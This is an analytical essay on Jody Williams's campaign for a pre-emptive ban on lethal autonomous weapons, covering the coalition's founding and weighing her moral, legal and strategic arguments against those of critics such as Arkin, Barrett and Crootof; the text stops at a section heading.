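# Jody Williams's campaign to ban lethal autonomous weapons

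## How did Jody Williams come to campaign against autonomous weapons?

Jody Williams is an American activist who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition she had coordinated. In 2011 she called in print for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Over the next two years she helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that seeks a treaty against such weapons.

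An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", while diplomats use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Writers on the subject usually classify weapons by the role left to a human. With a human "in the loop", the machine reaches the target and waits for permission to fire. With a human "on the loop", it attacks unless the person watching overrides it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody supervises the weapon or can recall it. The journalist Topol (2016) explained in *How To Save Mankind From A New Breed Of Killer Robots* that in this last case a person sets the terms of an attack (all enemy tanks on a certain plain, for example) without knowing which particular tank the weapon will hit.

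Remotely piloted drones such as the American Predator and Reaper belong in the first group. They may fly long distances by themselves, but a person at a screen picks the target and releases the missile. Williams has had to explain this often, because audiences hear "killer robot" and think of drones. In a 2015 Democracy Now! interview, *Nobel Peace Prize Laureate Launches Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, she asked listeners to imagine a drone that takes off, targets the room they are sitting in and blows it up, "all by itself".

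Some defensive systems already in service fit the plain definition of an autonomous weapon. The American Patriot and Aegis systems have modes in which they detect incoming fire and shoot at it with no human choosing the target, often too fast for anyone to object. The campaign does not target these systems. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, its first coordinator, told the writers' group Collective 20 that it was not seeking to ban Israel's Iron Dome or the US Navy's Phalanx. Its targets were machines like the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun on the border with the North, and the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles an area and dives into any enemy radar it finds. South Korea says an operator makes each decision to fire the SGR-A1, though Topol found many reports of an automatic mode. Campaigners called such systems "precursors", partly for diplomatic reasons, since governments would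 not join a discussion that put their existing arsenals in question. The word also let the campaign call for a pre-emptive ban on something that in part already existed.

### From landmines to drones

Williams began as a protester against the Vietnam War, according to the Nobel Women's Initiative's *Meet Jody Williams, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. She trained as a language teacher and earned a second master's degree, in international relations, in 1984. She spent eleven years opposing US policy in Nicaragua and El Salvador through projects connected with the wars there. Then the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and a German partner organisation hired her to build a coalition against antipersonnel mines. The coalition started in 1992 with two member organisations and Williams as its only staff member, and grew to some 1,300 NGOs in ninety countries.

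In the 2015 Democracy Now! interview, Williams described how she built the campaign against landmines. She first approached organisations that already dealt with mines: Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, which had documented the injuries, and Handicap International, which worked with amputees. She looked for members both in countries that made mines and in countries where mines killed people. She also sought out sympathetic governments, because protesters cannot write a treaty. In September 1997 governments agreed the text of the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo, outside the UN forum where earlier talks had failed, and the Nobel Prize followed three weeks later. As the negotiators finished, her campaign gave them its plan for holding governments to the treaty.

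In January 2006 Williams and five other women who had won the Nobel Peace Prize set up the Nobel Women's Initiative, which the Iranian laureate Shirin Ebadi had suggested. It aimed to use the prize's prestige to support women working for peace with justice and equality. It also gave Williams her own organisation to bring into later coalitions.

Williams came to autonomous weapons through drones. In 2010, while researching extrajudicial executions (killings by a state without trial), she read experts who compared the drones of the day to the Ford Model T, an early and crude version of what was to come. According to Topol, she went straight to the kitchen to tell her husband, Stephen Goose, who directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch. She had met him through the landmine campaign. They began informal talks about a new coalition.

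### "Borderless Battlefield"

In *Borderless Battlefield*, an article for the *International Journal of Intelligence Ethics*, Williams (2011) argued mostly against the American use of drones for targeted killing, above all by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). She discussed fully autonomous weapons only in one short section near the end and in parts of the conclusion.

Williams began by conceding that drones cost less than piloted aircraft, do not tire or panic, and "can save American lives". She objected that people used this last point to shut down discussion before it had begun. Between 2006 and 2010, the Pentagon's yearly budget for developing and buying drones rose from $1.7 billion to $4.5 billion, and its stock grew from under 3,000 to over 6,500. More than forty other countries were developing, making or buying them.

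For Pakistan she used the New America Foundation's tally of press reports, which ran from 2004 to 24 January 2011.

| Period | Reported drone strikes in Pakistan |
|---|---|
| 2004–2007 | 9 |
| 2008 | 33 |
| 2009 | 53 |
| 2010 | 118 |
| January 2011 (to the 24th) | 9 |
| Total | 222 |

The strikes killed between 1,374 and 2,189 people, of whom press reports described 1,097 to 1,754 as militants. The foundation put the share of non-militants at 21%, though its own ranges work out at nearer 20%. Other counts varied widely. Pakistani sources reported that some 700 civilians and 14 terrorist leaders had died over three years, while an unnamed American official put the toll over two years at 20 civilians and more than 400 fighters. Williams distrusted even the foundation's figure, which fell between these, because phrases like "low-level terrorists" reminded her of the body counts of the Vietnam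 War, and she wanted the government to publish its data. She thought the numbers raised "extremely serious questions" about whether the strikes were lawful. They do, but a seven-year total cannot settle those questions, because the test under the law of war compares the civilian harm expected from each attack with that attack's military advantage. Her best example therefore concerns the strikes aimed at one man, Baitullah Mehsud, head of the Pakistani Taliban. The CIA made some sixteen attempts on him before it killed him in August 2009, and by press counts those strikes together killed between 207 and 321 other people.

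Williams's legal argument, much of which came from Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, was that international law gives no right to kill without warning outside an armed conflict. An armed conflict needs organised armed groups and fighting of some intensity, and a president cannot create one by announcing a "global war on terror". Self-defence, she argued, did not justify such killing either, since it permits force only on the territory of a state responsible for an armed attack, and Pakistan was not responsible for the attacks of September 2001. CIA officers also had no right to take part in hostilities, because they wear no uniform and are outside the military chain of command. Williams included the opposing view of Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, who held that a state fighting an armed conflict or acting in legitimate self-defence owes its targets no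 legal process. She replied that the United States was setting precedents that would "come back to haunt it". She wrote as an advocate, and gave no count to support her claim that "many if not most lawyers" agreed with her.

She also worried about who was making the decisions. The CIA could pick targets based on a "pattern of life" seen through surveillance, without knowing their names. Private contractors did three-quarters of the maintenance and weapons loading for systems like the Predator. Companies that built robotic weapons were pushing for more of them and for looser export rules. "Technology must not be allowed to drive policy", she wrote, and called for public debate on which weapons the country developed and how much say corporations had in the choice.

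Williams's call for a ban grew out of a disagreement with one of her own sources, Edward Barrett, an ethicist at the US Naval Academy. Barrett had told Congress that unmanned systems carried moral hazards, and that the remedy was to inform and monitor the officials who decided on their use. Williams did not dispute this for drones, but she thought it did not go far enough for weapons with no human in the loop, since no one could fully anticipate what such machines would do and no tribunal could try one for a war crime. She argued that they "should be banned outright" before they reached the world market. She also quoted a defence contractor's answer that the United States had little choice but to continue developing them, because it could not accept another power doing so first.

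This argument has a gap, because nearly all the harm the article documents came from weapons that people aimed and fired, under a policy that people kept secret. A ban on autonomous weapons would have stopped none of that harm. The drone chapters support a narrower point, that a government which would not account for killings by its own officers was unlikely to account for killings by a machine. The campaign later kept the two subjects apart. Goose said in 2012 that the problem with a fully autonomous weapon was its nature, which was "not really the main problem with drones".

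### Building the coalition

The article appeared about a year and a half before the Human Rights Watch report that brought the subject wide attention, but others had raised the issue before Williams. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics and artificial intelligence at Sheffield, had been warning about armed robots since 2007, when a journalist's question at a press conference led him to spend half a year reading military planning documents. In 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with other academics, including the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro. In a November 2012 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter traced scholars' calls for a ban back to at least 2004 and noted that ICRAC had proposed a norm against the weapons at a meeting in Berlin in 2010. By her account, the first NGO to suggest an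 outright ban was the British group Article 36, in spring 2012.

None of this had got governments talking. "We could not have the international discussion going at all," Sharkey told Topol. Carpenter's research suggests a possible reason, since the best predictor of an issue's prominence in her studies of weapons campaigns was whether Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross took it up. On that view, Goose's organisation, Human Rights Watch, mattered more than any one laureate. It also had its own reasons for joining. Wareham told Collective 20 that autonomous weapons had been on the arms division's list of concerns for years, but that it didn't have the staff or time to pursue them. It acted after developments in 2011 alarmed it. This account and the kitchen story can both be true, and there is no way to measure how much Williams's alarm hastened the decision.

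In 2012 Wareham went to Sheffield and talked with Sharkey at his home for four hours. On 19 October seven NGOs met in New York and agreed to form a campaign. Wareham recalled in *Passing the Baton* that about a dozen activists were in the room, and that they had no funds, staff, website or allied governments. Commentators mocked the campaign's name. Officials, some of them serving officers, asked what had taken the campaigners so long.

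On 19 November, Human Rights Watch (2012) published *Losing Humanity*, a fifty-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It accepted that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but reported that many experts expected them in twenty to thirty years. It argued that such weapons could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians or judge whether an attack was proportionate, and that nobody could properly be held responsible for what they did. It called for a treaty and national laws to prohibit their development, production and use. Carpenter thought the report's focus on protecting civilians suited an audience of lawyers and soldiers. A reader who also opposed robotic warfare disagreed in the comments under her Duck of Minerva post, writing that the report was full of "unsupported assertions about what machines can't do" and that a movement based on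 them would end up arguing about the limits of AI.

Williams publicly backed the report the next day when she appeared with Goose in Democracy Now!'s *Killer Robots*. She said the new campaign would closely resemble the one against landmines, with a steering committee, work at national, regional and international levels, and partner governments.

That November the US Defense Department also issued its own policy, Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but, as Topol pointed out, the department had not defined "appropriate". Wareham still found the text hard to interpret years later, and told Collective 20 that it "curbs use but it green-lights development". Williams took a similar view of American policy in her 2015 interview, describing the United States as the leader in making such weapons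 and saying it wanted to "keep the door open" to them.

The campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013, the day after sixty people from thirty-three NGOs had met there to plan. The campaigners brought a friendly robot to Parliament Square to hand out stickers. By then, nine organisations, including the Nobel Women's Initiative, sat on the steering committee, according to the launch statement of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013). Goose had already worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions and on the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, which states banned before anyone had used them in war. Wareham had been Williams's assistant on the landmine campaign in 1996 and 1997, and had then set up the research project that checks whether states obey the landmine treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*. Richard Moyes of Article 36 coined the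 phrase "meaningful human control", according to the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI, though Topol credits it to *Losing Humanity*. The phrase came to stand for the campaign's demand that a person control the selection of targets and each attack.

Sharkey and ICRAC brought technical knowledge and some restraint to the campaign. Williams had opened her 2011 article with *The Terminator*. At the launch, Sharkey told reporters that killer robots were "not self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots" but computer-directed weapons, which an enemy could hack, jam or fool. He had never campaigned before and was glad to be working with others. Wareham ran the coalition day to day until March 2021, while Williams served as one of its main spokespeople.

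## Why does she say machines must never decide to kill?

As a spokesperson for the campaign, Williams argued that no machine should decide to kill a human being. This reason for a ban would hold even if an autonomous weapon never hit the wrong person. Her other reasons are predictions about what the weapons would do in practice, and better engineering or contrary evidence could in principle undermine them. She rarely separated the two kinds of reason. She gave most of her reasons in a 2016 interview for the Indian news site Firstpost, Mitra's *'Machines can't make life & death decisions'*, and again in the second part of *Killer Robots: A Third Revolution in Warfare?*, an undated essay for the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs* that refers to events of 2019.

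### The moral line

In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' 2013 launch statement, Williams said that letting machines make life-or-death decisions on the battlefield "crosses a fundamental moral line". In October 2019 she told reporters at the United Nations in New York that the weapons "are crossing a moral and ethical Rubicon" and that "a machine is not a moral anything", according to Navy Times. In the Georgetown essay she wrote that killing by machine violates the right to life and human dignity, because machines lack empathy and compassion.

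Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A decision to kill someone is permissible only if a being capable of moral judgement makes it.
2. A machine is not such a being.
3. An autonomous weapon, once launched, makes that decision itself.
4. So using one against people is wrong, however well it picks its targets.

Williams's argument needs the first premise, though she did not state it explicitly, and her remarks on empathy leave its basis unclear. She called such traits "essential" for ethical decisions in war, which makes empathy sound like a skill. If it is, a machine that decided equally well without empathy would meet her objection. For her argument to apply even to machines that decide perfectly, empathy must matter for another reason, perhaps because we owe anyone we kill a killer who can understand what a life is worth.

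Philosophers have had doubts about this. An artillery shell cannot understand that it is killing someone, and its crew often cannot see who it will hit. Some soldiers kill out of hatred, and it is hard to see how that gives the dead any dignity. A defender of Williams can answer that a person could have held back in both cases, but a person could also have held back from launching the robot. P. W. Singer, author of *Wired for War*, made a related point at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in March 2010. He said that robotics moves the human's part in the decision rather than removing it, so a designer may have settled years ago what a machine does today.

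Williams's best answer would be that the designer chose only the kind of target, and nobody decided to kill the particular person who dies. That argument is strong against a weapon that targets people, but much weaker against the Harpy, which targets radars.

In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow searched just war theory for a basis for the intuition that killer robots are wrong in themselves. He found the basis weaker than critics of the weapons have sometimes supposed, but still strong enough to support a prohibition. However, if robots would kill fewer bystanders than soldiers do, following the rule that machines must never decide to kill would mean that more bystanders die, and how many more is a question of fact.

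### Could a machine obey the laws of war?

Most of Williams's other arguments depend on facts of this kind. Reduced to their premises, they look like this:

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | Attackers must tell civilians from combatants and weigh civilian harm against military gain. Machines cope badly with the unexpected. | The weapons will break the laws of war. |
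| Accountability | Justice for a war crime needs a culprit. With a robot, nobody knows whether that is the maker, the programmer or the commander. | Victims will go without justice. |
| Bias | People write the code, and no person is free of bias. | The weapons will carry bias into their choice of targets. |
| Threshold for war | Dead soldiers and troubled operators restrain governments. Robots remove both. | Governments will go to war more easily. |
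| Arms race | States copy their rivals' weapons, and contractors profit from selling more. | Once one state fields them, others will follow. |
| Policing | Military equipment finds its way to the police. | Governments will turn the weapons on their own people. |

Williams told Mitra in 2016 that autonomous weapons "cannot possibly comply with the laws of war". In the Georgetown essay she was more careful, writing that machines would have difficulty reacting to changing circumstances. The difference matters because engineers can reduce a difficulty. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made this point at the Geneva talks in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). It said that arguments for a ban based on the technology of the day made "little sense", and asked what would happen if the technology improved,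 using the self-driving car as an example.

Recognising a tank or a rifle is a problem of perception, and machines have become far better at perception since 2016. In his testimony, Barrett named harder cases, such as soldiers who are surrendering or wounded, and enemies who try to fool the sensors. Proportionality is harder still, because no sensor can measure how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify. Williams's claim looks strongest here, though a commander could set the limit before launch, and commanders disagree about what it should be.

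The United States and Israel, which want to keep the weapons, have both claimed humanitarian advantages for them. The United States has argued in Geneva that autonomy could make attacks more precise and so spare civilians. Williams had already encountered the claim of precision in the debate over drones. In "Borderless Battlefield" she quoted the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, who called the strikes in Pakistan "very precise". She contrasted this with a high Pakistani count of civilian deaths, though the two former soldiers she cited for that count doubted it.

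The exchange shows how "precise" can mislead. A missile can hit the house it was aimed at and still kill the wrong family, because somebody chose the wrong house. An autonomous weapon would choose the target as well as hit it, so a drone's accuracy is weak evidence of how well a machine would choose. But the casualty counts don't help Williams either, because if anything they are evidence of how badly people choose.

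Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, starts from such human failings and has argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear or anger, and because it has no life to protect, it can wait until it is sure before it fires. Barrett told Congress that he "would not bet against him". He also said that data on remotely controlled weapons suggested their operators showed more restraint, because they were calmer and saw the damage clearly. If that was true, he thought, it would be unethical not to use such systems unless other factors weighed against them. Williams quoted Barrett's worries in 2011 but left out these remarks.

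Her reply to Arkin is, in effect, that a machine that can't feel anger can't feel mercy either. In a *Foreign Policy* article of June 2014, which the campaign reprinted in *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014), she objected that the weapons would remove "human judgment and compassion" from the decision to fire. Barrett's own evidence offers a better reply, because his calm operators were people. Remote control already gives an army many of the benefits Arkin hopes for, and it leaves the decision with someone who can feel pity.

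That works only while the radio link holds, and armies in current wars jam radio links. By November 2026, the use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, was growing in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon and Iran and in African civil wars, according to Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). The term covers a wide range of weapons. Some Ukrainian drones use their software only for the last stretch of the flight, to stay on a target the pilot picked before jamming cut the link, so a person has still made the choice Williams cares about.

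Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned the same month that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". That warning about risk does not settle whether machines choose targets worse than people do. To judge that, we would need to know which strikes the machines chose, whom they killed, and how a human crew would have done in the same place. Armies at war seldom publish such information. The weapons are already on the battlefield, but neither the claim that they spare civilians nor Williams's claim that they cannot obey the law has been proven.

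### Blame and bias

"Who is accountable?" Williams asked in a 2015 interview with Democracy Now!, wondering whether it was the programmer or Lockheed Martin, which built the machine. The natural answer is the commander, and Williams gave it herself a minute later. The interviewer asked who would control a swarm of robot planes, and she said it would be the commander who pushed the buttons to release it.

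So the problem is narrower than her question suggests. Criminal law generally requires that the accused intended the crime or at least knew of the risk. If a commander launches a well-tested weapon and it fires on an ambulance for reasons nobody foresaw, the commander neither intended the crime nor knew of the risk. A state could make commanders answer for whatever their weapons do, but it would then be punishing people for what they could not have known. Barrett took the difficulty seriously, and noted that Arkin was trying to design robots that would make responsibility traceable. Such a robot might even leave a better record than a soldier's memory. The CIA's drone strikes had also shown that having a person at the controls does not guarantee accountability.

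Williams raised the problem of bias in the Georgetown essay. She wrote that no neutral "superior intellect" would program the weapons, and she pointed to the known problems of facial recognition. Soldiers have biases too. An army can test a program before using it in ways that it can't test a recruit, but any bias the tests miss will be in every copy. Bias therefore seems a better argument for strict testing than for a ban.

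### Two swarms

One of Williams's examples is troubling even if the machines work exactly as intended. Two powers in conflict both have autonomous weapons. One commander sends a swarm of autonomous fighter jets armed with autonomous missiles, and the other sends a similar swarm in response. Neither side knows how the other has programmed its swarm.

Each side has good reason to keep its swarm's program secret, since an enemy who knew the program could exploit it. But the course of the battle depends on both programs. Each side can test its swarm against a thousand imagined opponents but never against the one it will actually meet, so nobody has tested the two together. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check that their new weapons are lawful, but Williams told Mitra that talk of it "makes me want to scream". Such reviews do not help much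 here, because each state can review only its own swarm.

Williams also worried about speed. She quoted Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who expected parts of a future fight to play out "in microseconds". A commander would notice too late that the battle was going wrong. Somebody might also hack or deceive one of the swarms. Williams thought such a crisis could escalate out of control, perhaps to the use of nuclear weapons.

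Generals have never known their enemies' plans, but in her example there is also no one in the middle of the fight who can notice that something has gone badly wrong and stop shooting. This is a serious worry about escalation, but it would apply even if the two swarms destroyed only each other, with nobody on board. Someone would also have to take the last step, to nuclear weapons, unless governments automate that too. And some leaders might refuse to launch a swarm at all because they could not predict what it would do.

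### Making war easier

Williams took an early version of the threshold argument from Barrett. He told Congress that unmanned systems lower the cost of war, and that a government that expects fewer losses may try less hard to find a peaceful way out. He meant unmanned systems in general, including drones. He also said that lower costs would help states pursue just causes, and that nobody had a duty to "maximize war costs".

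The argument changed as Williams repeated it. In 2014 she and other Nobel laureates warned that robots might make going to war easier and shift its burden onto civilians. Two years later she focused on domestic politics, telling Mitra that a government would no longer have to worry about "dead bodies coming to upset your public". But governments that use drones already avoid that problem, so this version of the argument counts just as much against the Predator, which the campaign was not trying to ban.

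In the Georgetown essay, Williams wrote that many drone pilots are badly affected by their work and leave it, and that some speak out. One former pilot called an operation "cowardly murder", and another learned after leaving that he had taken part in strikes that killed 1,626 people. A government that used autonomous drones would no longer have these pilots, the last people in the system whose conscience might trouble them and lead them to quit or speak out.

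This is the best version of the argument, but the restraint it describes seems to have been weak, since the strikes in Pakistan kept increasing even though a human pilot carried out each one. Barrett's other point still applies, since whatever makes it easier for a government to fight will also help it stop a massacre.

### Rivals and police forces

Williams wrote in 2011 that an arms race in robotic weapons had already begun. She cited Singer's estimate that countries other than the United States would account for two-thirds of world investment in unmanned planes in 2010. In her *Statement by Jody Williams, Nobel Peace Prize Laureate* (2015), she predicted that fielding autonomous weapons would start a new arms race and create a military need for them that did not yet exist. She told Mitra that autonomous weapons would spread as drones had. The wars listed in Deen's report suggest that she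 was right about the spread.

Her opponents fear the same arms race and conclude that their own country should not lose it. Both sides can be right, because each government may be safer building the weapons whatever its rivals do, even if all of them end up less safe than if none had. The arms race argument therefore supports a treaty that binds rivals, but gives a single state little reason to abstain alone. Inspectors would also need to be able to check compliance. Williams herself told Mitra that South Korea's border gun could become autonomous at the flick of a switch, so an inspection could not show how the gun would be set the next day.

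She also expected governments to use these weapons at home as well as in war. In an April 2015 press release from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, she objected to machines taking human life "on the battlefield or in policing". In Vice's *The Inevitabilities of Killer Robots*, she pointed to North Dakota, which had just allowed its police to arm drones with tasers, tear gas and rubber bullets. She told Mitra about a Brazilian riot-control robot, and in the Georgetown essay she warned that authoritarian governments would use autonomous weapons to put down protests.

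North Dakota's law covered weapons meant not to kill, on drones that officers fly. It shows how readily police adopt armed machines, but it is still a prediction that they will move on to machines that kill on their own. In April 2015 the U.S. delegation accepted in *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015) that using such weapons for policing, border control and crowd control would raise important questions, and said that human rights law and national law would apply. This is awkward for the campaign, which had taken its case to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), because the convention deals with armed conflict and a new protocol to it would not by itself bind the police.

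### Whose security?

Williams distrusts police drones and the companies that sell weapons because she believes in human security, the idea that people are secure when they have what they need and are safe from harm, which a strong state does not guarantee. In a 2021 interview, Inter Press Service's *World Moving Towards a Devastating Marriage of Artificial Intelligence & Weapons*, she said that money should go to people's needs, such as education, health care and housing, and "not the needs of arms producers". In the Vice article she said that governments give contractors billions of dollars to develop weapons, and the contractors then push for more. She had told Democracy Now! that soldiers and politicians should not be the only ones to decide which weapons are acceptable, and that the test should include how many people a weapon kills over time.

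Barrett began from a similar concern but reached a different conclusion. He told Congress that a democratic state has to defend its citizens' human rights with their limited resources, so an efficient weapon is a moral good. He also argued that the state owes its soldiers protection from needless risk. Williams had conceded in 2011 that drones are cheap and save American lives. She disagrees with him about how much of people's safety weapons can provide.

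Her view explains why she resents the spending, but it gives little reason to single out autonomous weapons. In the same 2021 interview, she applied it to modernising nuclear weapons. A ban also would not move money from defence to hospitals unless governments chose to do so.

### The public conscience

An old legal rule, now called the Martens Clause, seems well suited to Williams's moral argument. Diplomats added it to a treaty on the laws of war at the end of the nineteenth century because they knew they could not foresee every future weapon. Under the clause, as Human Rights Watch explained in August 2018, states are not to use weapons that depart from "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". According to the Arms Control Association, the clause also appears in the Geneva Conventions, their First Additional Protocol and the preamble of the CCW.

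Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. A 2017 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set out two readings. On the narrow reading, the clause is only a reminder that customary law still binds states on matters a treaty doesn't cover. On the broad reading, which human rights organisations tend to prefer, conscience and humanity can themselves make a weapon unlawful. In a 2018 report, Human Rights Watch took the broad view and argued that autonomous weapons conflict with both. At the CCW that April, it told governments that ethical concerns "trump all" the others. As evidence of public revulsion, it cited the AI experts who had threatened to boycott a South Korean research institute over its work with an arms maker, and the thousands of Google employees who had protested against a military project.

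The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked states to consider the clause in November 2015. Williams did not invoke it in "Borderless Battlefield", her 2015 statement, the Firstpost interview or the second part of the Georgetown essay. In these texts she argued on moral grounds and left the legal argument from public conscience to her allies.

In the Georgetown essay, Williams reported that 61% of people in an international poll "support a ban". She listed this with thirty countries and 4,500 AI experts as support that would build momentum for a treaty. Her figure matches a poll that Ipsos carried out for the campaign in 26 countries in 2018, but 61% of those respondents said they opposed the weapons. Someone can oppose a weapon and still doubt that a treaty against it would work. To use the poll under the Martens Clause, a lawyer would also have to say how large a majority amounts to a public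 conscience, and whether most people would still oppose the weapons if they believed, as Arkin does, that the robots would kill fewer civilians.

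## Why did she want a ban in advance instead of regulation?

Williams wanted governments to prohibit autonomous weapons before any army used them. She expected that once one army had them, others would need them too, and a ban would be much harder to get. She made this argument in 2015, when the CCW was in its second year of informal talks on the subject.

### Inevitability and military need

Williams kept hearing that the weapons were inevitable. In April 2015 she wrote in *Killer robots are not "inevitable"*, published in a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, that she and other opponents of the weapons had heard the word so often that a mallet swung as freely would have flattened them (Williams, 2015). She thought people used the word to discourage opposition, since nobody fights what they believe is bound to happen. That October she added that the weapons would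 be inevitable only if the people who thought them wrong did nothing.

She had a point, because people who believe autonomous weapons are inevitable stop resisting them and so help the prediction come true. A Duck of Minerva post added that countries do not always deploy the weapons they are able to build. But public apathy is only part of the problem, because each government may build the weapons if it expects its rivals to.

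Williams's argument about military need starts from the rivalry between armies. In her October 2015 statement, she said that no military had yet fielded lethal autonomous weapons, so the claim that armies needed them was "specious at best". If one army fielded them, its rivals would have to keep up, and the need would become real. A ban would then ask governments to give up something they had reason to want. In her Vice article, she wrote that the real "need" behind the research was "continued global military superiority and dominance".

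Her allies also preferred a ban to regulation because companies still make a weapon that governments only regulate, and others can then buy or steal it. *Precedent for Preemption*, a November 2015 paper by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, argued that only an absolute ban would keep the weapons from groups that would ignore weaker rules. The paper cited an open letter by AI researchers, who expected the weapons to be cheap enough to become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

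Williams's argument about need is weakened by the fact that an army can need a weapon that no enemy has. The British built the first tanks to cross trenches under machine-gun fire, when the enemy had no tanks. Williams herself told Mitra that no human being could respond in time to a barrage of incoming missiles. In Ukraine the need did arise, as she had warned, but at least partly because of the enemy's radio jammers, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered.

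### Blinding lasers

Williams cited the ban on blinding lasers as evidence that a ban in advance could work. In October 1995 the members of the CCW adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. China's delegation noted that states had, for the first time, outlawed an inhumane weapon before anyone had used it. In her April 2015 article Williams asked the CCW to show "the same dramatic leadership".

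Blinding lasers were a real prospect in 1995. According to Human Rights Watch, the ICRC warned that one would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and that manufacturers were about to export them on a large scale. Experts at a 1991 ICRC meeting estimated that rich countries would have the weapons to themselves for twenty or thirty years at most. This helped convince armies that they would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers than if everybody did. The United States had already invested in the technology but accepted the ban on condition that it could keep lasers for aiming and measuring distances.

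That is the bargain Williams hoped governments would make over autonomous weapons. The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, doubted that they would. She combined her own study of past weapons bans with a similar one by Sean Watts and listed twelve features that make a ban more likely to succeed. Only one of them, an active civil society, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

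The most important difference between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons is probably how useful they are. Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, because they could still dazzle an enemy temporarily, as American forces did in Iraq. They could even use lasers to kill, a result that Crootof called "morally bizarre". She argued that autonomous weapons are "uniquely effective" where a person could not survive or react fast enough, so an army that gives them up has no obvious substitute.

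The lasers were also easier to define and to check for than autonomous weapons. The protocol covers weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so a range-finder that blinds someone by accident does not break it. If an army used the banned weapon, its enemy would soon notice soldiers going blind. An autonomous drone may look like a piloted one and leave the same crater. The difference is in the software, so inspectors would face the same problem as with South Korea's switchable sentry gun.

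Human Rights Watch agreed that autonomous weapons were a much broader class than blinding lasers and, unlike the lasers, could transform warfare, but concluded that this made a ban "even more pressing". Crootof replied that the paper had not addressed how these differences affected governments' willingness to give the weapons up. She was right, because governments have more reason to ban a weapon that could transform war, but also more reason to want it. The laser protocol shows that governments will sometimes ban a weapon in advance when they lose little by it, but Williams needed them to ban weapons they had much more reason to want.

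### "Premature", "complex" and undefined

Some governments in Geneva said it was too early to go beyond informal talks because they needed more time to understand such complex technology. Williams called this a "diversionary tactic". She wrote that she did not have to be a nuclear physicist to see why governments should ban nuclear weapons.

The comparison with nuclear weapons supports her moral objection, since nobody needs to understand a machine's software to think that it should not decide to kill. It gives less support to her predictions about how the weapons would behave, which depend on technical facts. The world had also seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima before anyone campaigned against them. Human Rights Watch had a better reply, based on the precautionary principle, that scientific uncertainty is no reason to wait if a weapon is likely to do serious harm. Williams came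 close to this argument in her essay for the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, noting that states had declared moratoriums on other weapons while they discussed them. A moratorium would give governments the time they said they needed without letting development of the weapons continue.

They also said that they could not ban something they could not define. Williams told Mitra that negotiators always settle the final definition of a weapon last, and that the haggling over it was a ploy. Under her own working definition, a drone is a fully autonomous weapon if it has no human operator who decides "to push the button".

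This test is easy to grasp, but it is unclear which button press counts. Williams had accepted in her Democracy Now! interview that a commander would push buttons to release a swarm, yet she plainly counted the swarm as autonomous. She must have meant that a person has to decide on each target. Even then, a tired operator who approves whatever the computer suggests, one target every few seconds, would pass the test.

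The campaign later developed a fuller standard. In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard explained that meaningful human control requires more than switching a weapon on. Operators need to understand the weapon and its surroundings and have time to think. The weapon should behave predictably and let them call off an attack, with limits on where and when it operates and what it can hit.

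The definition of an autonomous weapon also affects whether a ban would come in time. Williams said in October 2015 that no military had fielded one, but a month later Crootof wrote that they were "in use today". Williams was excluding the automatic defences already in service, while Crootof saw no agreed way to distinguish these from the "fully" autonomous weapons that campaigners feared. In April 2016, Williams told Mitra that the weapons were "essentially real". She also said that some governments denied that the weapons existed to protect their own defensive systems from a treaty.

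Governments have since moved closer to a shared definition of autonomous weapons. According to *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a brief from the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, they generally agree that the term covers weapons that use sensors to find a target and attack it without a human command at that moment. The campaign said that these are not a class of weapon like landmines, since an army can set many different systems to work this way. Governments' agreement has not produced a treaty, so the lack of a definition cannot have been the only obstacle, which partly vindicates Williams. But the definition also covers missile defences that almost nobody wants to ban, so governments still have to decide which autonomous weapons are unacceptable.

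Mitra asked Williams whether using such weapons for defence would be legitimate. "It would depend," she said, adding that armies too often use supposedly defensive weapons to attack. She did not say what it would depend on, but it could be the weapon's purpose, or whether it fires at missiles or at people. The South Korean sentry gun is meant for defence, but it would shoot people.

### The arms industry and the name

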